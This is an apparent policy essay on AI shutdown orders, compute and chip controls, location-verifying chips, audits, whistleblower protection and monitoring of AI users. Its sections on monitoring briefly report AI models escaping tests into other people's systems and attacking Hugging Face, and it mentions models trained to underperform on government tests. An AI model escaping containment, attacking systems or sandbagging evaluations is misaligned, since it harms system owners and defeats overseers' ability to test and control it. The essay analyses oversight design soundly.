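NC12 gives operators the right to apply to the High Court when the government steps in to enforce the rules, for example by closing a building because it suspects an offence. The court could confirm, change or cancel the minister's requirements and order compensation. NC12 does not clearly give the same right to an operator that obeys the first order. That operator could still seek ordinary judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the minister acted lawfully, but compensation is much harder to get that way. A small change of wording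 would ensure that operators are not worse off for complying.

Shutting down a data centre can also cut off services unrelated to the dangerous AI system, such as a hospital's records or a city council's payroll. NC12 does not require the minister to choose a narrower order when one would be enough.

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June alongside many other new clauses, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. Clauses from backbench MPs seldom become law unless the government adopts them, and even if NC12 had passed, it would have had no effect until ministers wrote the regulations.

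### Halting orders, licences and state powers

Two broader American proposals appeared at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. One is a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost at once, but most of the draft's other provisions, including limits on how fast a company's models may improve, would take effect after 18 months.

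Hashim and colleagues think 18 months is far too long to wait, given how quickly AI is advancing. During that time, the Secretary could halt a model even though the government did not yet have the testing system and safety standards that should show whether it was dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised "due process" and described the emergency power as a response to "serious and immediate danger." That standard is sensible, but the drafters still need to specify what evidence would satisfy it.

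Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The model would be unavailable until the government acted, whereas an emergency power leaves it available until then. Licensing gives better protection against dangers that nobody has noticed yet, but it also lets a slow or hostile official block a model without declaring an emergency, or even making a decision. A licensing law therefore needs a trigger less than an emergency power does, but has more need of a deadline, with written reasons for every refusal.

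On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to pursue legislation from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 7 December, state legislators introduced bills that include emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

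Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in California, so a California order could affect users around the world. Neither the recommendations nor the SAFE outline defined "emergency", a weakness that Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out. If state and federal officials both had shutdown powers, a company could face conflicting orders, for instance if one government wanted a model shut down and the other depended on it for defence.

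China prepares for AI emergencies through its general system for disasters. Its emergency response law, first passed in 2007, covers four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. The government added AI security to its national emergency plan in 2025. During the response phase, officials may close premises and restrict the use of equipment, powers they could presumably use on a data centre.

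The Chinese law also requires officials to match their measures to the danger and to end them once the danger is under control. H.R. 9917 has only the first rule. But a company in China could not go to an independent court to enforce either rule. The first and last phases offer the more useful lesson, because officials who have rehearsed a shutdown and reviewed the previous one are less likely to switch off more than they need to.

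### The safeguard questions applied

The table applies the eight safeguard questions to the order the government used and the two most detailed proposals. Here, the fifth question is whether someone other than the official who issues the order evaluates the evidence.

| Safeguard question | June 2026 order | H.R. 9917 | NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence open to outside challenge? | No; officials described it orally | Only in court | Partly; Parliament gets the reasons |
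| Is the trigger observable? | No | Deaths and damage are; concealment and unintended goals mostly are not | Partly; a network compromise is, its likely result is not |
| Are the means reversible and limited? | Reversible, but every user lost access | Yes, if officials respect proportionality | Reversible, but a whole data centre may close |
| Are quotas avoided? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the evaluator separate? | No | No | No |
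| Can those burdened appeal to an independent body? | Only by arguing that the order exceeded the law | The company can; its customers cannot | Operators can, most clearly after enforcement |
| Does the power expire? | No | No | No |
| Are its use published and its errors compensated? | Copies of the letters reached the press; no compensation announced | Report to Congress with no deadline; no compensation | Report within seven days; compensation possible |

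The June order does worst, as one might expect, since it relied on a law designed for another purpose. It did little lasting damage because it was reversible and applied to a company with lawyers, customers and supporters in Congress. A smaller developer might not have survived 18 days without its main product.

Evidence from the population programmes supports independent appeal strongly but expiry dates only moderately, so the appeal process in H.R. 9917 is a more serious fault than the missing expiry date. But a company can tolerate a slow court if the order expires after two weeks, and a missing expiry date matters less if a judge can end the order within days.

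### Fixes that would not slow an order

Lieu argues that the bill is needed because powerful AI systems "can go rogue" and the government needs clear authority to shut them down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, adds that no current law guarantees that companies can switch off their own systems. The rule against a stay is based on the need to act quickly. A company that could suspend an order by filing a petition would nearly always file one, and an AI system attacking a power grid might do its damage before anyone had read the petition. Wrongly delaying a shutdown could lead to deaths, a more serious harm than the few days of business a company would lose to a mistaken shutdown.

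That argument is convincing for the first hours and days. It does not explain why an order should still be in force in its second month without a judge having looked at it. Congress could add several protections that would begin only after the model was off:

- The order lapses after 14 days unless the Secretary renews it with fresh written findings, and a judge must approve any second renewal.
- Someone outside the department decides the first appeal within five days.
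- The Secretary reports to Congress within seven days, as NC12 requires, and publishes a version without the technical details that would help an attacker.
- Customers who depend on the model can ask for an exemption or a slower withdrawal.
- A court can award compensation if the Secretary had no reasonable grounds.

A judge is required because American presidents have renewed national emergencies for decades with little resistance. Compensation carries some risk, since an official who fears a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars may hesitate to act when a model really is dangerous. Limiting compensation to orders issued without reasonable grounds would protect officials who make honest mistakes under pressure, and the government, not the official, would pay.

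The first appeal also needs a default outcome in case the outside reviewer doesn't decide in time. It would be safer to send the case automatically to a judge and keep the order in force for a few more days than to let the order lapse. A lapse could put a dangerous model back online only because an office was short of staff.

Other protections would delay an order. A hearing beforehand or a full outside review of the evidence could take weeks. A short written statement of the trigger and the evidence would take perhaps an hour, and checking whether other available models can do the same thing might take a day. In a case like June's, where nobody had reported an attack, that check would have been worth the delay, but during an attack it should come after the order.

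Some changes would strengthen the power. H.R. 9917 could allow a 72-hour order on credible evidence that an incident is imminent, which would have given officials a lawful way to respond to the Amazon report while they tested the report. The bill could also cover very capable models that have no sales yet, and drop the 30-day allowance where a shutdown order is in force. NC12's regular exercises would also help, because a company that has never tried to shut down its largest model may discover during an emergency that it can't.

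## Limits on computing power

A shutdown order applies to a model that already exists, while limits on computing power restrict the chips a developer needs to build one. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained why governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, and officials can count the chips inside and calculate how much work they can do. Suppliers can also withhold chips, which nobody can do with an algorithm once it is published. Very few companies design and produce advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features.

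A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a type introduced in 2022, cost about $3 billion and draw about 140 megawatts including cooling, as much as a small power station produces. A government can decide who may buy such chips, check where they are, or limit what developers do with them.

### Ranking countries

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy them almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips by the end of 2027, or twice that if their governments signed a security agreement with the United States. Approved data centre companies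 could import more, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count towards the cap.

The basic cap was the same for India and Malta, allowing one chip for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 11 Maltese.

The ranking only partly resembles aid triage. The Paddocks wanted to abandon countries they thought nobody could save, while the Commerce Department wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Limits on chips also don't cause starvation, and a company that cannot buy chips can often rent time on someone else's. But in both cases foreign officials judged a whole country and treated everyone in it alike. Ten members of the European Union were in the top group and seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle one. A medical researcher in Warsaw would have faced a national limit because of smuggling she had nothing to do with.

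Such people had no way to appeal. A company can ask a senior Commerce Department official to reconsider a refused licence, but it cannot use that procedure to challenge the rule itself. The export law also keeps most challenges out of court, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026. Foreign governments had to rely on diplomacy.

Diplomacy and lobbying were enough to defeat this rule. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and complained that it had demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. Exporters still need licences, under a system that began in October 2022, to send the most capable chips to China and several dozen other countries. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, which had been refusing nearly all applications for China, agreed to consider chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case.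 It limited sales of each product to China to half the volume sold in the United States.

American officials have also negotiated large sales to Gulf states one at a time. This is more flexible than the crude tiers of January 2025, but a buyer cannot know in advance what it must concede. Governments could read the tiers and object to them.

### Chips that report where they are

Export controls achieve little if buyers can smuggle the chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A week later a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, said in a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement that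 it had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry comments. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The Senate version would give exporters 180 days to equip covered chips with a way to verify their location. Licence holders would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or found somewhere other than the place named in the licence, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The department would also study other ways to prevent smuggling, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an editorial supporting the bill.

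The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version of the House text, allows verification through a signal from the chip, periodic inspections of the buyer's premises, or certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips.

The electronic method is called a ping. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could not get an answer from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, in under 26 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it look nearer. The method therefore shows roughly which country a chip is in without revealing which building it is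 in or what it is used for.

Nvidia opposes the bill under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It worries that foreign buyers may not trust a chip that responds to an American server, and that any added function gives hackers something new to attack. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the text "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. A company could still add one by choice, and a later Congress could require one.

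Once chips can prove where they are, a government might want to disable those that don't, much as Sanjay Gandhi put India's sterilisation camps to harsher use. Congress could make this harder by banning remote disabling and by requiring that chips report only which country they are in. Owners would also need a chance to explain a missed report before losing a licence, since a network fault can look like theft.

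### Pauses and bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning a system that beats humans at most mental tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations, each a single addition or multiplication (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

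The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A pause that ends only when a condition is met can last much longer than intended. If the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders, the pause could continue for years, whatever the evidence showed by then.

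A separate clause could have a larger and more immediate effect. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These traits include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors have said current models can automate research. If they can, the bill would ban models that companies already sell, and the 10²⁵ threshold would make little difference to them.

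Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, but it appears to be right about this clause. The word "possess" might even cover someone who had downloaded a published model, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" and say the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Lieu's bill, by contrast, requires a company to preserve the weights of a model that the government shuts down. Destroying a model protects against theft, but nobody could undo it if the decision turned out to be a mistake.

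Supporters of the bill include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In a speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency". He granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That reasoning works only if the precaution does little harm. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that a ban would delay medical breakthroughs and keep costs higher for families. Neither side has quantified the losses it expects.

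The Republican-controlled Congress was never likely to pass the bill. Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against AI that designs its own successors should be a priority for the next Congress, and that some Republicans might support it. Its drafters would first have to define the practice, which the September bill mentions once without defining.

In March, Sanders had already tried to limit the supply of compute. Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* describes an immediate ban on building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers, the environment and community consent. The bill would also restrict hardware exports to countries without similar laws, so the United States would again treat countries differently according to their policies. Local limits are already spreading, and in the November elections voters approved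 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres.

A president would struggle to impose a national training cap alone. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to demand new legislation for a power this large, though they think existing emergency law might suffice in a true emergency. In 2023, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to order developers to report on their largest models. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, objected that Congress wrote that law to secure supplies of goods for national defence, and that collecting information about AI models went too far beyond that purpose. A training cap would depart further from it, because the cap would restrict production.

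The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. Owners of more than 16 linked H100s, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities. The limits would apply until developers could build superintelligence safely, and the draft sets no date for deciding whether they can.

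### What a fixed threshold catches

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. A run of 10²⁵ operations therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $14 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a well-funded start-up.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that chips deliver about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. If both trends continue, what a threshold fixed today at 10²⁵ covers would change as follows.

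| Years from now | Cost of a 10²⁵ run | Operations needed today for an equally capable model | Cost of matching today's 10²⁵ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14 million | 10²⁵ | $14 million |
| 2 | $8.3 million | 9 × 10²⁵ | $920,000 |
| 4 | $4.9 million | 8 × 10²⁶ | $61,000 |
| 6 | $2.9 million | 7 × 10²⁷ | $4,000 |

Over time, the threshold becomes both too strict and too lax. It covers more small companies, because a training run above it costs a fifth as much after six years. It also exempts increasingly capable models, because developers can do far more with the same compute. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At these rates, a developer could match that model with 10²⁵ operations by early 2029.

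These are rough extrapolations. Some improvements in algorithms may work only in very large runs, which would make the last column too low. Progress may also be faster now than when Epoch AI made its estimates. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If algorithms are also improving twice as fast, the changes they cause would arrive in half the time.

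David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, has attacked a 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The table's cost figures support him. But raising the threshold to spare small companies would also exempt the more capable models they will be able to build.

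Lieu's bill sets its threshold at $100 million of computing power. That would buy about 7 × 10²⁵ operations today and nearly five times as many in six years, so small companies would stay below it for longer than they would stay below a fixed number of operations. The threshold doesn't account for better algorithms, though the agency would have to update the definition every year.

The SAFE AI Act draft avoids the problem by limiting how fast a company's models may improve. This addresses the actual worry more directly, but it requires an agreed measure of capability, and developers could train a model to do badly on whichever tests the government chose. The sponsors' November announcement, from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, covers safety frameworks, outside checks and civil penalties but does not explain the growth limits. The drafters also need to decide how to treat a company that is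 catching up with its rivals, since its models would improve faster than the leader's.

### The guardrails proposed in 2024

Sastry and colleagues favoured compute governance but warned that it could invade privacy and concentrate power. They proposed five guardrails, but current law includes only parts of them.

- Leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. American export law mostly does, because its licence requirements begin at a high level of chip performance.
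- Protect privacy through technology and practice. Export law has no general requirement of this kind.
- Use compute controls only where punishing harm afterwards would not be enough. The 2018 export law has a looser version, a policy statement that officials should restrict exports only as far as necessary.
- Review the thresholds regularly. American officials have changed their chip thresholds several times but follow no fixed schedule. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and lets the European Commission update the figure.
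- Limit officials' powers and give people a way to challenge decisions. American export law does worst here, for the reasons that the June order exposed.

The next table puts the safeguard questions to one limit of each kind.

| Safeguard question | January 2025 tiers | Chip Security Act, Senate version | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence open to outside challenge? | Partly; the department published its reasons but not its intelligence | Partly; smuggling cases can reach court | Partly; an expert board would advise the department |
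| Is the trigger observable? | Chip performance is; a country's trustworthiness is not | Yes | Operations mostly are; precursor traits often are not |
| Are the means reversible and limited? | Yes, though lost time is not recoverable | Yes | The pause is reversible; destroying a system is not |
| Are quotas avoided? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the evaluator separate? | No | Partly; companies verify, the department enforces | No; the department decides |
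| Can those burdened appeal to an independent body? | Hardly | Hardly, under existing export law | Accused people get a trial; users have no special appeal |
| Does the power expire? | No | No | The pause ends on a condition; the ban is permanent |
| Are its use published and its errors compensated? | The rule was public; no compensation | Reports go to the department; no compensation | Trials are public; no compensation announced |

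None of the three gives officials a quota of people or companies to catch, so they all lack the feature most closely linked to mass coercion. The location checks do best overall because they have a clear trigger and restrict very little. The Sanders-Casar bill has the heaviest penalties but some of the vaguest triggers, which is a more serious problem in a criminal law than in an export rule.

### Counting chips or watching people

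Supporters of these limits reply that controlling hardware intrudes on far fewer people than monitoring users and researchers. Inspectors could enforce a cap of 10²⁵ by visiting large data centres, without reading anybody's conversations. Mark and Scher also conclude that the American constitution's free speech protection does not cover hardware but probably does cover algorithms. A government that wanted to classify AI research would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Both authors favour strict controls, and Scher works at the institute that drafted the treaty, so they had no wish to find that obstacle.

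The supporters' argument is strong while the threshold is high, but as algorithms improve, a government that wants to keep controlling the same capabilities must either lower the threshold or restrict the research that makes training more efficient. The draft treaty already does some of both, since it would restrict certain AI research and begin monitoring at 10²² operations, which cost about $14,000 at today's prices. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so inspectors looking for unregistered clusters would have to search universities and ordinary offices as well as data centres.

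At the rates in the table, the ban's threshold would have to fall to about 10²² operations within four years to hold developers to what a run of 10²⁴ operations can achieve today. A run of 10²² operations would by then cost about $6,000.

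## Monitoring of AI developers and users

Counting the chips in a data centre shows roughly how large a model its owner could train, but not what the model can do or what people are using it for. To learn that, a government has to examine the developers or their users, and examining developers carries different risks of abuse from examining users.

The leading developers are few and have good lawyers. The main dangers in monitoring them are that examiners grow too friendly with the company or that officials use their access for other purposes. Users are far more numerous, and most would never learn that anyone had looked at their records. The danger to them is closer to that of the population programmes, where officials used records to find people and pressure them.

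### Companies reporting on themselves

The cheapest kind of monitoring relies on companies to report their own accidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would also require a report within 15 days when a company shuts down a model or cuts off a dangerous account, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

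Companies sometimes report embarrassing incidents. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got out of a test and into other people's systems, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. But a reporting rule depends on the company noticing the problem and admitting that the rule covers it. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models attacked Hugging Face. There was not yet an incident to report when staff raised those concerns.

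### Early access for the government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary system for testing models before release. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model. The developer and officials would choose those partners together.

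The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models the system covers. The decision is based on a classified test of hacking ability. The government chooses and pays its own testers, who work under confidentiality rules. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to publish anything. It also rules out using the system as a licensing requirement and gives no one rights they could enforce in court.

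Officials had until 1 August to finish the framework. Faegre Drinker reported that the White House later said they had met the deadline, but did not disclose the framework's contents or reviewers. In October Conner was still asking which models it covered and who had access to it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to fail them, and a detailed list of successful attacks would help criminals. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In June, Anthropic could show that other models matched what Fable had done only because it knew which tasks the Amazon researchers had used. If the evidence had come from a classified test, nobody outside the government could have made that comparison.

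The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds software flaws is useful for both. Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency would report the flaws it found or keep them for its own use.

The UK AI Security Institute has been more open. It published an account of its July test, in which a model attacked a real software project. American officials could also publish how many models they had tested, which kinds of ability they tested for, and what they found. Congress's auditors, some of whom have security clearances, could check the rest. Publication and auditing matter more if testing becomes compulsory, as it would under a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would replace voluntary access with an NSA review backed by penalties.

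### Who pays the auditor

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four parts: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement.

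Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the task force and the companies agreed in December that each company would hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January. The auditor could therefore start a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that there is no deadline for finishing an audit and that the "critical areas" the controls should cover remain undefined.

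Each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The accord doesn't specify what the auditor may see, so the company will probably decide that too. The reports go to the company's board, and none of the four parts requires anyone to publish them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why this arrangement is weak. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of nearly 500 factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit,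 and the factories cut their pollution.

The same rules might achieve less with AI companies, because the safety of an AI model is harder to measure than smoke. But in either industry, an auditor who can lose a client by being strict is tempted to be lenient.

Anthropic's draft bill deals with only part of that temptation. Under the bill, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. A strict evaluator would still be paid, but might not get the next contract. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could also certify themselves. He quotes Charlie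 Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, is stronger here. It would require independent verifiers and set standards and licensing requirements for them. Licensing should keep out incompetent firms, and the threat of losing a licence might restrain lenient ones. But licensing alone would not stop a developer from picking the most lenient licensed firm. Congress could follow the Gujarat rules by having the government assign verifiers at random and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also let verifiers publish a summary that the company cannot edit. Strong verification matters because FRONTIER would override state laws such as SB 53, leaving fewer other ways to catch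 what a weak verifier missed.

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The government would choose them and presumably pay them. They could watch a model during training, when it is still fairly easy to change. One of the sponsors, Celeste Maloy, promised "an outside set of eyes", but the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs did not explain in its announcement what the evaluators could see or publish.

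One model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It publishes most of their reports and moves them after some years so that they don't become too attached to the plant. The comparison is imperfect because a reactor's design changes slowly enough for an inspector to learn it, while an AI evaluator would need to keep up with the developer's own staff, who probably earn several times as much.

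Voluntary audits may still be useful as practice. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups said audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently". The Gujarat audits were mandatory but failed until the regulator took over choosing and paying the auditors. Independence seems harder to achieve than a mandate, and Congress could easily pass a law that requires audits without making them independent.

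### Employees who speak up

Auditors also miss what nobody writes down. Congress's auditors could not tell from the Indian Health Service's consent forms whether anyone had threatened patients. Peru's ombudsman found threats by starting from women's complaints. An AI auditor who reads only the documents a company supplies could miss just as much, so engineers who know about a problem need a safe way to report it.

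Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes Trahan as arguing that powerful laboratories should not be allowed to silence whistleblowers.

SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel. But it mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more employees, as well as contractors.

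*Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) also proposes rewards that rise with the severity of a verified risk. American financial regulators already pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the larger fines their information leads to. The September accord has no fines, so that formula would produce no rewards under it. Rewards could also encourage exaggerated warnings, which is a good reason to pay only for verified claims. The same protections should extend to officials who test models in secret, since hardly anyone else could report that a classified test was wrong.

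### Identity checks on cloud customers

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them from a cloud provider. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and keep them for two years after an account closed. They would also tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office a year later.

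There is a good case for some such check, because restricting chip sales while ignoring rentals mostly inconveniences honest buyers. But the check is hard to limit, since a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checking only customers who use very large amounts of compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations per training run would, for now, exempt students and most small businesses.

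Banking also shows how reporting duties can grow. American banks must report suspicious transactions and can face heavy penalties for missing one, but almost none for reporting an innocent customer. Banks, casinos and other financial businesses together filed about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal 2023. No official set a quota, but the penalties alone encourage over-reporting. A law that punished cloud providers or chatbot companies only for missed reports would probably do the same.

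### Chatbot records and the police

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and the companies usually keep the conversations for a time. American police normally get a warrant to read them, although Congress wrote the main law on stored communications in 1986 for email and similar services. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known case of investigators using a warrant to try to have OpenAI identify a user from his prompts. Agents believed the suspect ran websites for child abuse images, and he had described two of his prompts to an undercover officer.

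That search began with evidence against one person. A company or government could instead scan everyone's conversations for signs of danger, but this would flag far more innocent people. Suppose a service has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning a serious attack. A filter that catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users will flag 990 planners and about a million innocent people. Reducing the false alarms a hundredfold would still leave about ten innocent people for every planner flagged. Human reviewers can clear many of these people, but only by reading their conversations.

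Doing too little is also risky. In 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over violent conversations but decided not to tell the police. The following February the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nobody can be sure a report would have prevented it. OpenAI refers some cases to the police when its reviewers see an imminent threat to someone else, and a clear legal standard would help it decide which ones.

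Governments may also want to use AI for surveillance. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its government business. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found that this was unlawful retaliation, but delayed the ruling for a week so the government could appeal. The case connects monitoring of developers with monitoring of users, because an agency that can block a company's sales could use that power to get data on its users. The officials who test models should therefore have no say over requests for user data.

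### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The most developed argument for watching everybody comes from Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if making a nuclear bomb had required only some glass, metal and a battery.

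His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. The world is exposed because police cannot reliably stop people from doing things in private, states cannot reliably cooperate, and a few among billions of people would choose mass destruction.

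If one person in a million would use a nuclear weapon that was easy to make, that would be 8,300 people worldwide. Police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious.

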